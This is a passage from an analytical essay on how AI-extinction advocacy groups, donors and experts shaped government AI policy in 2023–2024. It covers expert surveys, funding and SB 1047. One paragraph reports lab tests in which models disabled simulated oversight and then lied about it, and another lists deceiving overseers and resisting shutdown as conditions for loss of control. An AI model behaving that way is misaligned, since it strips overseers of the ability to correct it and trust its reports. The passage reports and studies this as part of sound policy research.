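New governments sometimes dismantle such measures. Floyd cites Italy, where the previous government had made certain vaccinations compulsory to protect unvaccinated children and people with weak immune systems. In 2018 the Five Star Movement moved to overturn the program, stressing parents' right to choose, although measles was as infectious as before.

Floyd notes that some scholars, including Andreas Behnke, deny that anyone can request that an issue be desecuritized, because linking it to security at all makes it a security issue again. On this view, a critic who keeps insisting that AI will not kill everyone helps keep the idea in circulation, and the threat would fade only when people stopped discussing it. Floyd disagrees, and treats a request for desecuritization as one way for a functional actor to object.

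A change of referent object is harder to notice because the government still calls the issue a matter of security, but it can change a lot, as Floyd's discussion of the environment shows. Environmentalists have long opposed military attempts to securitize the environment, partly because these may simply exempt defense departments from environmental law. Many of them support treating environmental damage as a security issue in poorer countries if the aim is to protect the people there.

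AI policy could change in the same way if a government stopped describing AI as a danger to humanity and started describing rival nations' AI as the danger. It might then spend more than ever on AI security. But if it used the money to build more powerful systems faster than its rivals, it would be doing what FLI had asked laboratories to stop. Budgets and counts of speeches about AI threats are therefore bad measures of these organizations' influence, unless a researcher also checks whom or what the government says it is protecting.

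### A repealed policy and a surviving agency

Suppose a government requires companies to submit their most powerful AI models for testing before release, and sets up a technical agency to do the tests. Two years later, a new government repeals the requirement but keeps the agency, so submitting models becomes voluntary.

On Haas's account, much of the experts' influence could survive, because the agency would still employ people who understand the problem as the community does, and ministers could consult it after the next crisis. But the agency's existence alone would be weak evidence of this. Haas also observes that bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets, so an agency might survive by dropping everything its founders cared about. A researcher would need to know whether the staff still tested for loss of control and whether anyone used the results.

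In Keck and Sikkink's account, the network has lost influence over policy but kept some over procedure. They would expect its members to remind the new government of the country's earlier promises and embarrass it over the repeal. If nobody protested, or if protests did the government no harm, the network would have almost no influence left, however many people the agency still employed.

In the functional actor account, the meaning of the repeal depends on the reason for it. A minister who called the danger exaggerated would be desecuritizing AI, and the agency would remain only because the government had not abolished it. A minister who cited competition with a foreign power might give the agency new work, such as examining that country's models. The agency would then be part of a different security policy, in which its original advocates might have no say.

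A later accident could help distinguish these explanations. If ministers turned to the agency and restored compulsory testing on its advice, that would best support Haas's account. If they restored it only after campaigners had publicized the broken promise, that would best support Keck and Sikkink's. The functional actor account would gain most if neither the agency's advice nor the campaign succeeded until a leader again declared a threat to humanity. Events could easily combine these sequences, so their order and the reasons officials gave in private would matter more than the restored rule itself.

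| Account | Source of influence | Condition for lasting | Sign of decline | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Officials' reliance on experts who agree about causes | Institutions keep using the experts' ideas, with state backing when someone resists | After a crisis, officials turn to other advisers | Do agency staff still apply the community's causal beliefs, and do ministers use their findings? |
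| Transnational advocacy network | Shared values, symbols and pressure on governments that have made promises | The network moves from words to conduct and keeps holding governments to their promises | Governments break promises at no political cost | Does public criticism make a government restore a measure or comply with it? |
| Functional actor | A government's willingness to treat AI as a threat to humanity | The government keeps both the threat and humanity as the referent object | The government drops the threat or protects the nation instead | Whom or what do official documents say the measures protect, and do the measures match? |

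## Whether experts agreed about the risk

The epistemic community model applies only if the relevant experts agreed, by shared standards, on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether they did depends on who counts as an expert. Thousands of researchers publish on AI, but most do not work on safety. The AI safety community is a much smaller network of people who study or campaign about the risk of catastrophe. The signatories of the two texts included members of both groups, as well as people from neither, such as Wozniak and Harari.

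### What AI researchers thought in late 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, less than five months after CAIS published the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. About 15 percent of those reached took part. The organizers offered each participant $50 and described the subject only vaguely in the invitations, so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to answer. The researchers thank Tegmark and Tallinn of FLI for their help, so the survey was not wholly independent of the organizations whose claims it bears on, although the researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

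Participants received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

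The researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, but their answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. A minister who consulted two of these researchers at random might have heard 1 percent from one and 30 percent from the other.

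Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among people asked about loss of control as among those asked the general question. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but estimates this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for policy.

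A smaller survey in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, had found the same medians of 5 and 10 percent. Over the same period, researchers' forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, so they came to expect powerful AI much sooner but did not, on the whole, come to think it more dangerous. If ministers began to listen in 2023, it was probably not because most AI researchers had changed their minds about extinction.

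The survey supports the extinction statement better than the pause letter. About 70 percent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues also asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

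### Why researchers disagreed

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts' views differed. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements drawn from earlier interviews with researchers.

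The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. These are causal beliefs in Haas's sense, so the experts disagreed on a kind of belief that an epistemic community has to share.

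Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Reading the 2023 signatures as a poll could therefore mislead. People can agree that a danger deserves attention while holding very different views about its size and cause, as the interviews with early signatories of the pause letter showed.

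Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (the supervision of AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

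But people who find an argument convincing also tend to read more about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field's experiment gives some reason to prefer this explanation. Each participant read a short passage, either Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed in either group. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the effect would probably have been clearer if ignorance were the main obstacle.

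A deeper source of disagreement may be what people accept as evidence. Field relates the two clusters to a divide between an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about the extreme case of very advanced systems. An engineer who asks for an example and a philosopher who offers a thought experiment judge arguments by different standards, so more data about current chatbots will not necessarily settle their disagreement.

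Another problem is that signatories select themselves, which can have a strong effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, held at Harvard University, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40 and 60 percent. The wording differed slightly from that of the 2023 survey and two years had passed, but most of the gap between the audience's estimate and the researchers' 5 percent probably reflects who chose to come.

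### Agreement inside the safety community

A defender of Haas can accept all this, because Haas required agreement within the community, not across a whole discipline. Disagreement among AI researchers at large therefore need not matter, though members of the safety community must still agree with one another.

Safety researchers and academics in Field's survey disagreed about some aspects of the risk more than others. The safety researchers were nearly unanimous in rejecting the claim that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, with an average score of 1.3 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. Academics averaged 2.9. The two groups were closer on whether advanced AI systems will develop self-preservation drives, where safety researchers averaged 3.7 and academics 3.4. The survey included only ten safety researchers, and probably only seven answered these items, because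 all their averages are multiples of one-seventh.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, the period in which governments responded to the two texts. Seven accepted, at least in part, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two rejected it outright. Alex Turner thought language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want, and that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and worried more that AI would lock in extreme inequality. David Krueger, who had suggested the single sentence that became the extinction statement, saw the fundamental problem as humanity's inability to coordinate.

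They also disagreed about what to do. Three favored slowing AI development in some way, while Turner regarded proposals for a pause as a panicked response to baseless models of the threat. Seven stressed regulation, while two said they were unenthusiastic about it. When the interviewer asked about the movement's mistakes, some named its insularity and reliance on theoretical argument, and others the call for a pause. The sample was small, and the interviewer chose people partly because their opinions differed. But nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff hold some of the field's most pessimistic views, so the real range was probably wider.

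Experts still disagree about the risk. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a small summit for leaders of work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent, and the range was 5 to 95 percent. Even 5 percent is alarming, so these leaders agreed that the danger is serious. But someone who puts the probability at 95 percent will probably recommend very different policies from someone who puts it at 5 percent.

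The leaders also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy work and campaigns aimed at companies were among the top choices, while only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. These choices look more like those of Keck and Sikkink's advocacy network than those of Haas's epistemic community. They are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the question was about additional resources, and a leader who thinks technical research is vital may also think it already has enough.

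One could save the epistemic community account by limiting the community to those who share the takeover theory, which would bring it much closer to Haas's definition. But each narrowing excludes some of the recognized experts who made the two texts impressive, and governments had less reason to accept the authority of the smaller group that remains.

### How the field tests its claims

A study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, describes where the field's shared beliefs come from. It examines four ways the community produces and spreads knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find work through the community's advisers, and later discuss research on its forums. In 2022 the community's ideas reached the mainstream, partly through large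 donations from the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

Ahmed and colleagues call this group one coherent epistemic community because its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. Those methods could satisfy Haas's definition, but the same setting makes errors harder to catch. Forum readers who already accept the main premises are likely to check the steps of an argument more carefully than the premises, and prize judges reward whatever they find persuasive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about the wider field, arguing that it escaped the problems of academia by building its own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too.

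In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. Navaie coded all ten papers alone and treats them as a pilot for a larger study. By his calculation, the share of papers in the field that cite at least one of these outside checks could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for research meant to justify confidence that something will never happen.

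Ajeya Cotra, who works in the field and was one of the 17 interviewees, wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that the arguments about superintelligence were speculative and that the field was far from a "bulletproof consensus on anything". Cotra does not think the arguments are wrong. Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of global warming was also speculative, and scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus on it. Cotra fears that there will not be that much time with AI, but hopes that faster progress will also produce evidence faster.

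If Cotra is right, the safety community of 2023 may have resembled climate science long before climate scientists reached a consensus. The community could still have been correct and influenced ministers, but consensual knowledge in Haas's sense would not explain that influence.

### The dissenters

The best-known skeptic was Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. According to Field, LeCun believes that the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero. The three prizewinners were therefore split two to one, and a government that deferred to them would have had to follow the majority.

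The skeptics had serious arguments. Some respondents to Field's survey doubted that neural networks could ever lead to general intelligence. One pointed out that current language models have no motives or objectives. Others objected to forecasts that extrapolate past trends, because trends can stop. If they were right, the warnings of 2023 concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, and nobody could know in advance what dangers those machines would pose or which precautions would be right. The growth in AI's abilities since then has weakened the argument from technical limits, but it has done much less to settle whether more capable systems would turn against people.

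Scholars of AI ethics raised a different objection. Days after FLI published the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied. The letter had cited their well-known paper on the harms of language models. They argued that hypothetical future minds were distracting people from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media, and they called for rules to make companies transparent and accountable. One of Field's respondents said that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the safety field's view of existential risk to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, and adds that this view makes danger part of the concept of AI, whatever users do with it.

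Researchers showed little sign of letting talk of extinction push present harms aside. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86 percent thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same about worsening inequality. Many of them must have worried about present and future harms together. But the ethics scholars were mainly complaining that talk of extinction took up the attention of politicians and journalists, which is much scarcer than concern, and a survey of researchers cannot show how ministers spent their time.

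The ethics scholars come fairly close to being a rival epistemic community. They shared a commitment to people harmed by technology, a belief that these harms result from how companies build and sell AI, and a policy of holding companies accountable. They arguably had better tests of validity than the safety community, because an outsider can check whether a system misidentifies dark-skinned faces. But they included computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists, and may have disagreed among themselves as much as the safety community did.

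LeCun and other technical skeptics fit the definition less well. They shared a conclusion but held different causal beliefs, since some thought that neural networks had reached a dead end and others thought that engineers would keep powerful systems under control. They also had no common policy with the ethics scholars, many of whom wanted strict rules for companies like Meta, where LeCun worked.

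If two communities of experts were offering governments advice in 2023, Haas's theory can explain why governments listened to experts, but it cannot fully explain on its own why they listened to one group more than the other.

### What the International AI Safety Report records

The governments at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a regular scientific report, in effect asking experts to establish what they agreed on. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The section on loss of control gives the skeptics' view plainly, though a reader might suspect a bias toward alarm because Bengio, who chairs the report, signed both of the 2023 texts.

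The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think they are implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

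The contributors did agree on what would have to be true for such a disaster to happen:

- AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown.
- They would need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, because someone directed them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended.
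- People would have to deploy them where they had the access and permissions to do serious damage.

In February 2026 the report found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory tests, including models that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. It also judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. Models have become much more capable since, so that judgment is dated. It is harder to predict how they will tend to behave, and the report found too little evidence to say whether current systems' tendencies would carry over to more powerful ones.

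A shared list of conditions is a real form of agreement, because researchers can use it to decide what to measure, and it is more than the extinction statement offered. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the first edition of the report on the lack of expert consensus about loss of control, then mentions the extinction statement as an example within that "diversity of opinion". It thus treats the experts whose signatures CAIS had gathered two years earlier, to show how many were worried, as one side of an open question. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research.

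The order of events is a problem for the epistemic community account. In Haas's theory, experts reach a consensus and uncertain governments then draw on it. With AI, governments first held a summit, where they commissioned a joint assessment from experts. More than two years later, the experts reported that they still disagreed about how likely the danger was.

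## What the funders and AI companies contributed

Expertise alone cannot explain why governments listened to those who feared extinction, because experts disagreed too much about the risk. Money may explain part of it. A few rich donors funded FLI, CAIS and some of the staff who advised American politicians on AI. Two of those donors also owned shares in an AI company.

### Who paid for FLI and CAIS

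Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the field's donors and organizations. The chapter also gives the size of Musk's gift to FLI. The figure for Buterin's gift comes from the Wikipedia article *Vitalik Buterin*. The figures for CAIS come from Open Philanthropy and from *Center for AI Safety*, a grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

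| Donor | Recipient | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | FLI | 2015 | $10 million | Grants for AI safety research |
| Vitalik Buterin | FLI | May 2021 | $665 million | Unconditional, partly an endowment |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | February 2023 | $1.43 million | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
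| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | April 2023 | $4.03 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | CAIS | October 2023 | $1.87 million | About one year of operations |

CAIS depended heavily on one funder. The four grants add up to $12.5 million, and Open Philanthropy had recommended $10.6 million of that before CAIS published the extinction statement. Good Ventures describes the April grant as support for research, field-building and advocacy, so the donors knew they were paying partly for persuasion. But Open Philanthropy called its October grant an "exit grant". If it had wanted CAIS to speak for it, it probably would not have withdrawn less than five months after the statement made CAIS well known.

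The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that in 2024 it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors, spent $17 million and covered the difference from its endowment. At that rate, Buterin's $665 million gift would last 39 years, though he gave it in cryptocurrency and FLI may have received less when it sold it. FLI does not accept money from big technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and it says Buterin has no role in its decisions. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving.

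FLI names Tallinn as the one donor who influences its positions, because he has sat on its board since it was founded. He also gives to many other organizations. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024, the pledge required him to give 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reports that he gave $51 million.

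### Paying for policy staff

Donors also paid for people to work inside government, which attracted much less attention than the open letters. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.87 million to train fellows in AI or biosecurity policy and place them in full-time posts, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the program. Its placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries in Congress and federal agencies.

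In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of the program, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments also had such fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

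Horizon's fellowship program grew. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, almost as much as Open Philanthropy's four grants to CAIS combined, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

A fellow's contribution to a bill is much harder to trace than the signatures on an open letter. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursues no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 slightly complicates his account. It said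 the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

The number of placements probably overstates the fellows' influence on AI policy. The fellow in one of the three senators' offices worked mainly on biotechnology, and a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a semiconductor law.

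These fellowships fit Haas's idea of institutionalization better than anything else in the record. The network's supporters and critics both told Politico that Congress had few staff who understood AI. Some fellows stayed on in permanent jobs. But Haas says much more about why uncertain officials want experts than about who pays for them. A senator who cannot afford an AI specialist may take whichever one is offered for free. Scholars of AI ethics could have been just as useful to the same offices if someone had funded them on the same scale.

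In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $15.5 million to RAND, where some of Adler's arms controllers had worked, for research on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, wrote that he had shared a detailed proposal for licensing AI with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. RAND denied that the money had any bearing on its recommendations. In September Alstott testified in the Senate, and Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened.

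### Where each account puts a donor

Keck and Sikkink count foundations as possible members of an advocacy network, so Open Philanthropy fits their model easily. A donor who owns part of a company that the network wants to restrain is harder to classify, because the donor belongs to both the campaign and its target.

Haas treats cooperation that brings the members no material benefit as a sign of an epistemic community. By that standard, a donor's shares would be a reason to doubt that a group is one. A researcher could reduce that doubt by showing that the donor held the same beliefs before buying the shares.

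Under Floyd's rule, donors who stay silent are not actors. Newsio reports that Moskovitz signed the extinction statement, though not the pause letter. Signing the statement makes him a requester. Buterin has said publicly that AI may "end humanity for good", but that is not clearly a request for anyone to act.

### The charge that the warnings served the companies

Critics had good reasons to ask whose interests the warnings served. The heads of three AI companies had signed the extinction statement, and the field's largest funder had close links to two of those companies.

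Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By October 2023, an Open Philanthropy officer was on Anthropic's board and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky later joined the company. Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic. Fortune (2020) reported that his investment company held just under 9 percent of Faculty, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments.

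Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the existing monopolies. She also shared the ethics scholars' worry that present harms were being neglected, some of which AI companies might prefer to keep off the agenda. Neither argument depends on anyone being insincere, because a rule can protect incumbents even if its proposers only wanted to prevent a disaster.

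Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive. He said the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that the officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. This promise largely answers the charge of personal greed, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

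The order of events also counts against the charge, at least for the people who started the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to speed up advanced AI, turned to its dangers in 2005, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But Campos and Schiff also show that belief and investment became linked early on. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

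Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, but only Tallinn signed the call for a pause, which would have applied to Anthropic too. A donor's investment in the company therefore does not predict whether he would sign. Musk's signature is easier to explain by self-interest, since he launched an AI company four months after signing and a pause would have given it time to catch up. But he had also paid for FLI's safety research eight years before he signed.

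Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone. Many experts disagreed, according to Politico, and the companies were divided. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Whether a rule favors large companies probably depends on how it is written. If every developer needs a license, the companies with the most lawyers have an advantage, but a rule that applies only to very expensive models exempts their smaller competitors.

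### SB 1047: from a sentence to legal duties

The following year California's legislature considered a rule of the second kind, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to run safety tests on these models (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). They would also have had to adopt a plan for preventing catastrophes, be honest with the public about it and submit to outside audits. If a model caused serious harm, the quality of the plan would have affected the developer's liability.

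The bill's three co-sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund (the political arm of CAIS), Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill, according to the California State Senate.

On 21 August 2024, less than fifteen months after Altman and Amodei signed the same sentence about extinction, their companies sent very different letters about California's SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and asked for federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Two days after OpenAI's letter, people who had joined the company to work on safety warned state leaders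 that AI companies might create systems capable of critical harm (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, 2024).

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections, according to ThePrint, and Meta argued that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. Unlike Meta's leaders, the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement.

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. By its own account, they accepted many of its proposed amendments and left the bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

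Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them for critical decisions or in risky settings. He wrote that small specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

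These reasons fit Haas's account well. Newsom accepted that experts had identified a real problem, but he did not think they knew enough to justify this remedy, and the experts had not agreed on how likely the danger was. But his stated reasons may not have been decisive. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, and a governor who wanted to please it would also have had a reason to ask for more evidence.

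One of Newsom's arguments resembles one in Anthropic's letter. Anthropic had written that "strategies for mitigating risk are in a state of rapid evolution", and Newsom wrote that "strategies and solutions for addressing the risk of catastrophic harm are rapidly evolving". Both called for rules that could adapt. The similarity is weak evidence that the letter influenced him, because many people were making the same point. If it did, he still reached a different conclusion about the bill, which Anthropic thought was probably worth having.

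### What the split says about motive

CAIS is unlikely to have been a front for OpenAI, Google or Meta, because its political arm sponsored a bill that all three resisted. The bill also partly supports Levine's argument, because it spared smaller developers and several of the largest companies fought it.

A subtler version of the charge is still plausible for Anthropic. The company already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and had told Wiener that this was a reasonable burden for any company able to train a model the bill covered. A law that made its competitors do the same would have added relatively little to Anthropic's own burden, and the amendments it asked for would have removed some of the state's strongest powers over it. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe, and thought that rigid rules would do more harm than good, could have written the same letters.

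The split reveals even less about why the executives signed in 2023. Altman and Hassabis may have believed the statement and still thought SB 1047 was a bad law, as Newsom did while accepting that the threat was real. OpenAI may have preferred federal rules because it sensibly wanted to avoid fifty different state laws, or because it expected Congress to do nothing. Their companies' opposition does show that a signature on the statement was a poor predictor of which binding rules a company would accept.

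### An elite project and its limits

Campos and Schiff contrast the movement against extreme AI risks with the climate and animal welfare movements. The older movements presented their causes early on as social problems that ordinary people could help to solve, for instance by eating less meat. The AI movement presented its cause mainly as a technical problem for researchers, which gave the public little to do. It therefore relied on experts, a few donors and personal ties to the companies. Campos and Schiff compare these ties to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives.

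They suggest that such ties may deter the movement's main organizations from funding anything that AI companies would see as too hostile. Their example of an alternative is Henry Spira, an American animal campaigner with little money. He threatened the reputations of companies such as Revlon with advertisements and demonstrations, while still talking to their employees, until the companies made the changes he wanted. In 2023 the AI movement had plenty of access to companies but very few ways to put pressure like this on them.

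The ties helped with publicity, since company heads' signatures helped put the extinction statement in the news around the world. They helped much less once the movement wanted legal duties, because the companies could use their standing with politicians against it. The coalition behind SB 1047 was broader than the one behind the statement and included labor organizations, but it was not a mass movement. A year after vetoing the bill, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder transparency law that followed the advice of experts he had appointed after the veto, according to Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

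Campos and Schiff also warn that a movement with few donors is exposed to those donors' risks, as FTX's grantees had discovered, and they recommend a broader base of support. That would probably make most organizations safer. FLI is a partial exception, because Buterin's single gift let it ask the whole industry to stop without worrying whether companies, the public or even its next donor would approve.

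## What moved governments in 2023

Governments did so much about AI in the months after the pause letter that it is tempting to give the letter the credit. Haas proposed a slower way to show influence, which he called "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher would:

1. identify the members of the expert community;
2. establish their principled and causal beliefs, preferably from what they wrote before they had any influence;
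3. trace their activities and show that they influenced decision makers at particular times;
4. name credible outcomes that their influence ruled out;
5. look for other explanations of what the decision makers did.

He also wanted comparisons across countries and periods. The same steps work for campaigners and those who request securitization, if the researcher traces pressure and requests as well as advice.

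For 2023, the dates alone settle some of the argument.

| Period | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause letter (22 March) | Announcement of the Foundation Model Taskforce, 13 March | Chip export controls and Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022; AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act, April 2021; first draft article on general-purpose AI, November 2021 |
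| Between the two texts | White paper on AI regulation, 29 March; £100 million for the Taskforce, 24 April; Sunak's meeting with three chief executives, 24 May | White House meeting with four chief executives, 4 May; Senate hearing with Sam Altman, 16 May | Letter from 12 members of the European Parliament, 17 April |
| After the extinction statement (30 May) | Announcement of the summit, 7 June; Bletchley Declaration, 1 November; AI Safety Institute, 2 November | Voluntary commitments by seven companies, 21 July; Executive Order 14110, 30 October | Parliament's position on the AI Act, 14 June; von der Leyen's speech, 13 September; political agreement on the AI Act, December |

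Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement can have caused anything in the first row, and the statement cannot have caused anything in the second row either. The British white paper came out only a week after the date on the pause letter, so officials had almost certainly written it beforehand.

### Britain: a taskforce changes direction

Rishi Sunak's government first planned its taskforce on foundation models (large AI models adaptable to many uses) mainly for economic reasons. In its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" capability and wide adoption by businesses and public services. They planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public purchasing. Safety was already part of the plan, partly because ministers thought people would not adopt systems they distrusted. They also wanted Britain to be a "global standard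 bearer for AI safety".

Officials had also heard of extinction risk by then. The white paper briefly mentioned it as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger. FLI's March letter therefore did not introduce the idea to the British government, although it may have helped ministers take it more seriously.

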